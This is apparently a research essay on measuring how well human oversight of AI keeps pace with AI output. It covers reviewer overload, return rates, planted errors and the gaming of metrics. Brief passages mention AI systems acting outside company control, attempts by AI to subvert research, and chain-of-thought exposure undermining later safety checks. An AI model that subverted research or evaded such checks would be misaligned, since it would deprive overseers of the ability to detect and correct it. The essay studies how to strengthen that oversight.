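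Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, modelled a service whose staff work faster when the queue passes a threshold, but whose customers are then more likely to come back. Working faster helps only if staff finish more items for good in the same time. A reviewer who handles 10 items an hour, of which 20% return, finishes 8 for good. At 12 an hour with 40% returning, the reviewer finishes only 7.2 for good, but at 15 an hour with the same 40%, the reviewer finishes 9. *When to Use Speedup* proves that working faster can make a stable service unstable, although in other conditions a service needs the extra speed to remain stable. Where speeding up does harm, the service can switch at random between a calm state and a congested one.

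Reviewers may check less under pressure even if they are neither tired nor careless. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue in which each minute spent on one AI output delays everything behind it, so a sensible reviewer skips outputs that seem unlikely to contain an error. In one numerical example, risky outputs become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the reviewer's threshold for checking an output from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer would check an output with a one-in-four chance of error before the change but not after it. This is a mathematical result, and how strongly real reviewers react this way is an open question.

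Project managers have a related idea, the rework cycle, in which poor work returns as extra work and delays the project. *The rework cycle*, an article from the Project Management Institute, recommends tracking the quality of completed work as well as the amount. It includes a category for undiscovered rework, which people believe is finished but will have to redo. In AI oversight, undiscovered rework is the escapes nobody has found yet, so a team can seem to be coping while it builds up work for later.

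### What is known about reviewers under load

There appears to be no published measurement of how the return rate in AI oversight changes with load. The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* provides some evidence about attention. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. In another third, the defect made the tests fail, and in the rest the code was correct.

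People resolved 50% of silent defects straight after a visible failure, but 9% when one correct task came in between. This drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the 9% figure comes from six people. Over the whole experiment, people did about as well before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

If the short-lived effect is real, incidents partly counteract overload, because each one makes reviewers more careful for a while. But the benefit would be small if a single uneventful task ends the effect.

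The experiment also hints that a long queue could be harmful by leaving reviewers less time for each item. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference does not prove that slower reviewers catch more. Still, a reviewer with a quota of ten items an hour would have an average of only six minutes for each.

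*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Of these reviewers, 77.8% reported an increase in the number of pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

Reviewers also seem to discuss AI-written changes less. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of pull requests from AI agents received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of those from people. The gap was smaller for pull requests that went through without any human review, which made up 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's in the average project. Overload could be one reason reviewers comment less, but agents may also submit simpler changes. These figures do not show how many of the lightly reviewed changes later caused incidents,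 which a return rate would measure.

Reviewers might get worse even if their workload stays the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, argues that long use of AI erodes the skills and vigilance that oversight needs. It also describes a hypothetical feedback loop, in which developers train models on the responses of inattentive overseers and so reinforce poor oversight. Experience with AI and volume of AI work usually increase together, so a team that tests for overload should record how long each reviewer has been checking AI work.

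### Slower growth can look like worse oversight

A company's failure share can rise just because its use of AI has stopped growing so fast. Suppose the total load grows by a factor *g* each month, and each failure creates new work one month later. This month's failure demand comes from last month's load, which was smaller. The share is therefore:

failure share = r ÷ g

With a return rate of 0.3, the share of oversight work caused by earlier failures is 20% if the load grows by 50% a month, 25% if it grows by 20%, and 30% if it does not grow. When a company that has been growing by 50% a month suddenly stops growing, its share rises from 20% to 27% in the first flat month and 29% in the second, even though its checks miss exactly as much as before.

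Fast growth can also hide a decline in oversight quality. If the return rate rises from 0.3 to 0.45 while monthly growth goes from zero to 50%, the share is still 30%. This is a serious risk for AI companies, since usage may grow fastest just after they release a new model, when overseers are least familiar with its errors.

The distortion increases with the delay before failures return. With growth of 10% a month and a delay of three months, a return rate of 0.3 gives a share of 0.3 ÷ 1.1³, or 22.5%. Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum similarly concluded that hospital planners need to model returning patients separately if the arrival rate changes noticeably during a patient's stay.

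If growth and the delay are steady, a team can correct the share by multiplying it by *g* once for each month of delay. A better method is to select a group of items and directly measure their return rate by counting the later items each one causes over a set period, such as the next 90 days. Every group needs the same follow-up time. Otherwise, work from the newest AI model will look better only because its faults have had less time to surface.

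### Better detection can look like worse oversight

Suppose 500 faults get past a company's reviewers in one quarter, and later checks find 40% of them, or 200. In the next quarter the reviewers improve, so only 400 get past them, but the later checks also improve and find 75%, or 300. The company records 50% more missed faults, although the real number has fallen by 20%. Any search for old errors can have this effect, as OpenAI's scan for past grading errors did.

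Planted errors can correct for this. The team inserts known faults into work that reviewers have already approved and counts how many the later checks find. It then divides the observed escapes by that detection rate:

real escapes ≈ observed escapes ÷ detection rate

In the example, 200 ÷ 0.40 gives 500 and 300 ÷ 0.75 gives 400. If the team plants errors before the first review, it measures that review's catch rate instead. A team that wants both rates needs both kinds of planted error. In either case, it should use an isolated copy of the system or make sure the errors cannot take effect, and keep a list so that it can remove every one. Work on planted errors is planned testing, so it is value demand, and the team should leave these errors out of the count of real escapes.

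The correction needs many planted errors. With 100 in each quarter, the uncertainty in the detection rates alone gives a range of about 400 to 660 real escapes for the first quarter and 360 to 450 for the second. These ranges overlap, so the team could not be confident that escapes had fallen. With 400 planted errors in each quarter, the ranges narrow to about 450 to 570 and 380 to 420, and no longer overlap.

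The planted errors also have to be equally difficult in each period. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A team that planted easier errors the second time would think its checks had improved. The team should also avoid reusing errors, because people learn. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of the experiment and 51% in the second, after practice and seeing how their earlier solutions had done.

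A planted error should count as found only if someone dealt with it, because an alert that everyone ignores doesn't prevent any harm. In 31% of the failed agent runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, an agent or tool flagged a deviation, but no response removed the faulty state.

Even a careful correction applies only to errors similar to the planted ones. If a new AI model makes errors that nobody thought to plant, the detection rate for those errors could be far lower.

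### Separating capability from volume

When a company adopts a better AI model, it usually starts using AI more, so comparing the months before and after the change mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the extra work. The company can separate the two by introducing the new model to different teams at different times, in random order. It then compares the change in the return rate for teams that have switched with the change for teams still waiting. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

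*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of an AI mandate at one company, uses data from the tools themselves to establish when each developer started using AI and how heavily. An oversight team could keep similar records, since a team that officially has the new model may hardly use it.

To measure the effect of volume, the company needs to compare busy and quiet periods under the same AI model. It could limit some teams' use of agents for a month, again choosing the teams at random. The return rates below are invented to show what a full comparison might find.

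| | Low volume | High volume |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| New model | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Higher volume raises the return rate by 0.04 with the old model, and the new model raises it by 0.03 at low volume. Together they raise it by 0.13, which is 0.06 more than the sum of the two. This may be because the new model's errors are harder to notice, which matters most when reviewers are busy. Chan and colleagues, writing about AI research and development, list harder-to-notice errors as one way automation could widen the oversight gap. A company that made both changes at once would know only that its return rate had risen by 0.13.

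If the same reviewers check work from both models, a large amount of work from the new model leaves them less time to check work from the old one. The return rate then rises for both groups of teams, and the difference between them understates the harm. The company should therefore assign models by reviewer group, so that each group checks work from only one model.

The rest of the measurement should stay constant, including the coding rule, the accepted rate of false alarms, the list of work that counts as oversight, and the follow-up time. If the coding rule has to change, the team can code one sample under both versions to see how much the change affects the results. People may give harder tasks to a better model, so both models should do some of the same tasks.

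Detecting a rise in the share takes more data than estimating the share once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, a team needs to code about 350 items from each of two periods. For a rise from 30% to 35%, it needs about 1,370 from each. Comparing the changes in two groups takes roughly twice as many items from each group in each period. Smaller companies may be able to detect only large changes.

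The team should also decide in advance what result would count as bad scaling. A reasonable rule is that the entire 95% range for the elasticity, after correction for growth and detection, must be above 1.

Comparing load with value demand still misses one effect of capability, because a new model can change how many first-time checks each task needs. If an AI system does *N* tasks, and each task needs an average of *v* first-time checks, then:

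L = N × v ÷ (1 − r)

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much first-time review different systems need. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in every answer, and answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician. The researchers used half the cases to choose that level and the other half to test whether the AI and clinician together were right at least 76% of the time.

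| System | Accuracy without review | Share of cases sent for review | Lowest reviewer accuracy that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73.1% | 32.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 69.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Newer versions did not always need less review, since GPT-5.6-Sol needed more than GPT-5.5.

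With a return rate of 0.3, 10,000 such cases would create a load of 5,600 items with GPT-5.4 and about 4,230 with Sonnet 5, although the failure share would be 30% for both. A company should therefore report its total load per 1,000 AI tasks alongside the elasticity.

These review needs are uncertain. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and did not have clinicians review the cases. GPT-5.6-Luna would miss the target if reviewers were right less than 89% of the time, so it might meet the target with rested reviewers but not with overloaded ones. The results at a single target are also noisy, because some systems use only a few levels of confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%, even though Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right.

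### Whether automated review removes the problem

The overload calculation assumes fixed capacity, but AI can also do some of the checking. If automated review increases capacity as fast as the load grows, an elasticity above 1 need not lead to a crisis. Chan and colleagues point to better checking tools, the detailed records that AI agents leave of their work, and continuous monitoring, which people would not accept for themselves. Automation could also free researchers to do more oversight, although they might instead spend the time making AI more capable.

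The evidence for automating some narrow checks is strong. In Anthropic's experiment with altered permission prompts, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

Evidence from code review is less encouraging. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects around the introduction of GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025. Reviews of people's contributions became more efficient, but contributions written by bots took longer to review and merge. Submissions rose sharply after projects adopted the tool. Human contributions later declined, while the increase in bot contributions lasted. The researchers conclude that the tool added to the maintainers' burden overall because it encouraged more submissions, which corresponds to a higher *N* in the load formula.

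Surveys and correlations are weaker evidence, but they do not show a clear benefit either. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI could clear up minor issues and let them concentrate on design. Yet those who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of reviews, possibly because teams with the worst backlogs were the most likely to adopt it. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve and had lower-quality comments on average. Difficult changes may attract more comments, so the bots did not necessarily cause the delay.

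Bartolucci and Vivo provide a test for whether AI assistance relieves an overloaded team. The time people spend checking the AI's output, plus the expected time for later rework, must be less than the time they would need without AI. For automated review, the comparison should also include rework caused by human reviewers' mistakes.

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to review a code change, 2% of changes contain a fault that the person misses, and each missed fault causes 10 hours of work. The average total is 30 + 12 = 42 minutes per change. With an AI reviewer, a person spends only 5 minutes checking its verdict. If 5% of changes now contain a missed fault, the total is 5 + 30 = 35 minutes, so the company saves time. If 7% do, the total is 5 + 42 = 47 minutes, and the company loses time even though review time per change has fallen by 83%. The company breaks even at about 6.2%.

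In the case where the company saves time, its failure share by hours still rises from 29% to 86%, because most of the first-time review is gone. More than twice as many faults also reach its systems, and the hours saved do not account for any harm to users.

An already overloaded team also has to automate enough of its work to stop its queue from growing. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main numerical example, the AI route takes 15% less human time per task than the manual route, including rework. If the work exceeds the team's capacity by 10%, the team has to send at least 61% of its tasks through the AI route. If it exceeds capacity by 20%, even sending every task that way would not be enough.

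They also warn that AI can look efficient when its errors create work for someone outside the measured workflow, such as customers, auditors or another team. A company that tests an automated reviewer should therefore introduce it to some groups before others and track the resulting incidents in every department. It can then compare human hours per 1,000 changes, including rework, and plant errors to check whether the reviewer misses faults that people would have caught.

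## Choosing what to fix and preventing misuse of the figure

A team that knows its failure share still has to decide which failures to prevent first. In the sampling example, the 48% share by hours came from 175 failures among 400 sampled items. Those failures might have three main causes or fifty, and the team can find out by grouping the coded items by cause.

### Ranking causes by hours

In the sampling example, each alert in the sample represents 10 hours of work, each exception request 6, each red-team finding 24 and each incident task 30. The causes in the table are invented.

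| Cause | Failures in the sample | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers cannot see who gains access to data | 4 findings, 30 incident tasks | 996 |
| Staff close fixes without retesting them | 20 findings, 10 incident tasks | 780 |
| Nobody checks test environments before use | 20 incident tasks | 600 |
| An approval rule also covers comments in the code | 5 alerts, 40 exception requests | 290 |
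| All other causes | 46 items of various types | 664 |

The approval rule caused the most failures in the sample but took far fewer hours than the three causes above it, so a team that ranked causes by number of failures would fix the wrong cause first.

These estimates are rough, and one large incident can distort them. If all 30 incident tasks in the first row came from one incident, the next period might have none. Seddon argues that only predictable failures can be prevented, and that managers who treat a one-off as a pattern make the work more complicated. The team should check whether a cause appears in several incidents or in an earlier sample.

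A cause should be something someone can change, so "careless reviewer" is rarely a useful entry. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why managers favour such entries. People look for causes close in time and place to the problem, so a manager who sees a machine operator producing defects blames the operator, when the real cause may be poor maintenance months before. A reviewer who approved a fault is just as close to the problem, while the person who designed the review screen without a list of access rights is no longer there.

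The right fix also depends on how many teams share the cause. Turner and colleagues advise studying the data and repairing the process when a fault lies within one service. If it arises between several services, they advise experimenting and learning across organisations. For example, one engineer can narrow the approval rule, but unchecked test environments may be harder to fix if the evaluators, the security team and an outside supplier each assume that someone else checks them.

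### Comparing prevention with rework

Suppose agents often leave files out of the summaries that reviewers read, so reviewers approve incomplete changes that come back for a second review. A program that compares each summary with the actual changes would take 80 hours to build and would remove 30 hours of rework a month. The payback time is:

80 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.7 months

The program would save 360 hours over a year, or 280 after subtracting the 80 hours spent building it. If it needed 5 hours of upkeep a month, it would save 25 hours a month and make up the building time in 80 ÷ 25, or 3.2 months.

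This assumes that the fix keeps working. Repenning and Sterman point out that all improvements eventually lose their effect, and do so faster where products and people change quickly, as they do at AI companies. If a new model arrived after two months and wrote complete summaries, the program would have saved only 60 hours after taking 80 to build. If its monthly savings shrank by 20% each month, it would still save more time than it took by the fourth month. If they shrank by 40%, it would save only 75 hours in total. A fix that works for any model, such as a list of access rights on the review screen, can therefore be worth more than one designed around a particular model's errors.

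The payback period should start when the fix begins to work, not when staff begin to build it. Repenning and Sterman report typical delays of a few months for simple processes and several years for complex ones like product development.

### When a rare failure comes first

Now suppose the team has only 80 hours for prevention this month, and a second problem would also take 80 hours to fix. Agents keep their access keys after finishing a task, and the team estimates a 2% chance each month that an intruder will use one to copy customer records. Cleaning up would take 600 staff hours, so the expected rework is 12 hours a month.

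| | Incomplete summaries | Leftover access keys |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rework per month | 30 hours | 12 hours |
| Payback time in staff hours | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Likely harm beyond staff time | Short delays | Stolen customer records |

The summaries rank first by staff hours. But if the theft would do $2 million of harm and an hour of staff time costs $100, the leftover keys have an expected cost of about $41,000 a month, compared with $3,000 for the summaries.

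The 2% is a guess, so the team should work out how wrong it could be before the order of the fixes changed. The order would change only if the monthly chance of a theft were below about 0.15%, or roughly one theft every 57 years. The team doesn't need a precise probability to decide that the danger is greater than that. It can fix the summaries the following month, losing 30 hours to the delay.

Some harms are hard to quantify. The company can list a few of these in advance, such as a death or a model acting outside the company's control, and give top priority to any cause that could plausibly lead to one. Redwood Research estimates that preventing most chain-of-thought exposures would take a couple of person-weeks, which is also about 80 hours. The main reason to spend that time is to protect a later safety check, not to avoid the work of an investigation.

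Fixes like these are consistent with Seddon's point about predictability. Staff can remove leftover keys, which are there every day, even though nobody can predict when an intruder will find one.

### The capability trap

Teams often know which fix they need but never make time for it. One common reason is what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap. Their theory draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications.

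People under pressure can work longer hours, but only up to a point. After that, they find time by skipping maintenance, training and improvement. At first this seems to work, because equipment keeps running for a while without maintenance. Then breakdowns increase and repairs take up more time, leaving even less for maintenance.

The same could happen in AI oversight even if reviewers stayed just as careful. Suppose a team has 100 hours a month left after its first-time checks. It spends 70 on rework and 30 on prevention, which is just enough to keep rework steady. Each hour of prevention below 30 adds half an hour to monthly rework from then on, and each hour above 30 removes half an hour. In month 1, an incident adds 20 hours of rework, and the team takes them from prevention. The table shows what happens next, with and without 40 extra hours for prevention in month 2.

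| Month | Rework, no help | Prevention, no help | Rework, with help | Prevention, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 65 | 35 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

Without help, rework in month 5 would take 104 hours, more than the team has. Help keeps rework falling, which frees more time for prevention. Fewer than 30 extra hours would only have delayed the team's decline. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how one bad month can start a spiral and why a small amount of help may not stop it.

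Managers may not notice the trap, because pressure appears to work. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers demand the equivalent of six more productive hours per person each week. Workers get two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by spending less time on improvement and training. The managers see a gain of six hours and conclude that the workers had been slacking, so they apply more pressure next time.

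Shifting effort to prevention usually makes things worse at first. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a prevention programme. Managers kept going because a training game had prepared them for the increase. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team also stopped a waste of butane that cost $1.5 million a year. Team members had known how to fix it for eight years, and the repair took two weeks and $5,000.

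At the chemical company Du Pont, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted a similar programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The programme may not explain the whole difference, because the plants that joined may have been run by the people keenest to improve.

An oversight team should reserve time for prevention and protect that time during incidents, borrowing staff if necessary. When a fix frees up time, some of it should go into the next fix. At Du Pont, company-wide job cuts limited the programme's expansion.

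### Whether the share should be a performance measure

An engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened". A record of failure hours by cause could change that, because managers could see the hours fall after a fix. They might also be tempted to set a target for the failure share. People who study oversight and public services disagree about how much to rely on such figures when judging performance.

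Chan and colleagues argue that companies need more data to tell whether human review is keeping pace with AI output, and that governments need it to decide what companies should report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. They urge companies to track how automation affects oversight, and governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with companies' figures combined into industry totals.

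Turner and colleagues warn against using failure demand to manage performance. Deciding what counts as failure demand takes judgement, so people under pressure can easily change what they count, and comparisons between organisations would make staff less open about problems. Morris and Walley also say the method should not be linked to performance management. They say it needs a culture in which people can admit errors, which they think many public services lack.

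Seddon adds that targets can create failure demand. English planning departments had eight weeks to decide an application. To meet the deadline, they refused more applications, attached more conditions, or asked applicants to withdraw and start again, all of which created more work.

Outside pressure can work, however. An LSE summary of research by Gwyn Bevan quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who credits the English policy known as "targets and terror" with a sharp and steady fall in hospital waiting times. *Are performance indicators used for hospital quality management* notes that publishing hospitals' results seems to encourage hospitals to improve, even though patients make limited use of them.

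Waiting times are a much clearer measure than the failure share. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* compares measures such as waiting times to dials, which people can read directly. It calls imperfect measures such as death rates "tin openers", because they can raise false alarms and miss real problems. A high death rate is a reason to investigate a hospital, not proof of bad care. The failure share is also a tin opener, since better detection or slower growth can raise it. The success of waiting-time targets is therefore weak evidence that a target for the failure share would work.

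The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Chan and colleagues propose neither a failure share nor a target for one. They suggest government reporting on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and how companies divide their computing and spending. These suggestions do not include Metric #9, which would identify escapes and which they rate as moderately to highly sensitive because it could expose weak oversight.

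A company could use the share internally to find causes, without tying targets, bonuses or staff rankings to it. A regulator could instead require the company to do the count, keep the records, and report severe incidents and what it did about them. An independent body could check the records, in line with Chan and colleagues' suggestion that third parties corroborate companies' figures.

A company can ignore a bad failure share if no one else sees it, but staff who expect a regulator to see every code may become less frank. Requiring companies to follow the process, but not to reach a particular result, reduces this problem without removing it. Comparisons between companies would also need shared coding rules and outside checks.

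### Lowering the share without improving oversight

Within months, English councils found ways to look good on National Indicator 14. Seddon describes a county council that reported a suspiciously low 15% because its managers had counted failures as value demand. Other managers told staff to ask customers not to call back.

The table lists similar tactics in AI oversight, with a sign and a countermeasure for each.

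| Tactic | Sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel failures as "value" or "undetermined" | The share falls, but the same causes take as many hours as before | An outsider recodes a random sample of old and new items without seeing the original codes |
| Discourage reports | Staff report fewer problems, while users and monitors find as many | Let staff report anonymously, and compare reports with planted errors |
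| Close or hide appeal routes | Appeals fall, but blocks and bans do not | Review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed |
| Stop retesting old fixes | Repeat findings fall along with the number of retests | Set the test schedule in advance and publish how much of it staff completed |
| Loosen rules or alert thresholds | Alerts fall on the day a setting changes | Apply the old setting to a sample of later activity and check what it would have caught |
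| Add easy first-time checks | The share falls, but total failure hours do not | Report failure hours next to the share |

Small changes in recording can have large effects on the share. In the sampling example, the share by hours would fall from 48% to 41% if staff recorded only half of the incident tasks. Testing less can raise or lower the share, depending on which tests are cut. Halving all the red-team work would raise it to 51%, because most of that work is value demand, but dropping only the retests that reveal failed fixes would lower it.

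Discouraging staff from reporting problems may do the most damage, because it delays repairs as well as hiding the problems. Engineers at one company that Repenning and Sterman studied called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each hid known defects in the hope that someone else would have to admit to a problem first. The company found out about the defects late, when repairs cost more. A growing delay between a failure and its discovery may therefore be another sign that staff are holding back reports.

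Some of these changes can also be legitimate improvements. For example, narrowing the approval rule to exclude comments should reduce exception requests. But if the agents' code changes then cause more incidents, the company has loosened the rule too far. Someone whose pay does not depend on the share should approve each rule change and record the reason.

Safeguards should apply to senior managers as well as reviewers. A briefing from the University of Auckland on targets for hospital emergency departments concludes that senior managers' strategies may explain gaming far better than the morals of front-line staff. It also finds that organisations get better at gaming a target the longer it is in place, so an auditor should not check for the same tactics every year.

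Payment can also discourage prevention. Turner and colleagues quote Hensher and colleagues' remark that one person's waste "is always another's income". A contractor paid for each alert reviewed loses money when the company removes the cause of false alarms. A fixed fee, or a bonus for finding causes, might work better.

### Costs that fall outside the company

A company can also lower its failure share by shifting the work to other people. For example, it could replace a support team with a form that requires users to collect their own evidence. Its hours would fall, but users might spend far more time than the company saved.

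In *A deeper look at failure demand in healthcare*, Turner and colleagues (2026) found this kind of hidden burden on patients and carers throughout health care, and described it as "invisible to every metric". Patients chase referrals and lose earnings, and some carers give up work to deal with services on a relative's behalf. One family got no information from an adult ADHD service until about five months after their son turned 18. In the meantime, they paid £400 for a private consultation and £200 for each follow-up.

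The costs can also fall on other organisations. Seddon describes how failures at HMRC sent people to councils, landlords, charities, lawyers and the courts for help, and puts the preventable cost to the public sector in the billions of pounds. Turner and colleagues describe a person who used many public services over 14 years at a cost of nearly £2 million, or about £140,000 a year. More intensive and personal support reduced the annual cost to £13,000. The case is extreme, but no single service would have seen the total cost.

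In the contractors' case, the company counted 48 hours of its own work. If it had to notify 2,000 customers, and each spent half an hour checking what the contractors could have seen, the customers would lose another 1,000 hours. False alarms also take users' time. If each of the 42,000 successful appeals against Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 took a reviewer ten minutes and the user two hours, reviewers spent 7,000 hours and users 84,000. The ten minutes and two hours are assumptions, and the users' total leaves out any work they could not do while banned.

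Reducing the burden on people outside an organisation can look wasteful from inside it. A participant in Turner and colleagues' workshop said that improvements for patients would "just look like a cost". Similarly, an AI company might spend 80 hours writing clearer ban notices and save no staff time, even if the notices saved users thousands of hours.

A company can estimate part of the losses outside the company by asking a random sample of affected users and organisations how much time and money they lost. It should report this estimate separately from the failure share, which covers only oversight work, but include it when ranking causes. Complaints can help identify those causes. Morris and Walley report that Gloucestershire Constabulary set up a team to sort expressions of thanks and dissatisfaction and look for repeated themes.

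The estimate will be too low because some people leave without complaining and others never learn that a failure affected them. For harms such as the exposure of medical records, a description of what happened and how many people it affected is more informative than a number of hours.

The argument for outside accountability is strongest for losses that fall on users and other organisations. A company has reason to reduce rework that takes up its engineers' time, but much less reason to reduce its users' unpaid work. A regulator could require estimates of these losses without asking for the company's internal failure share.
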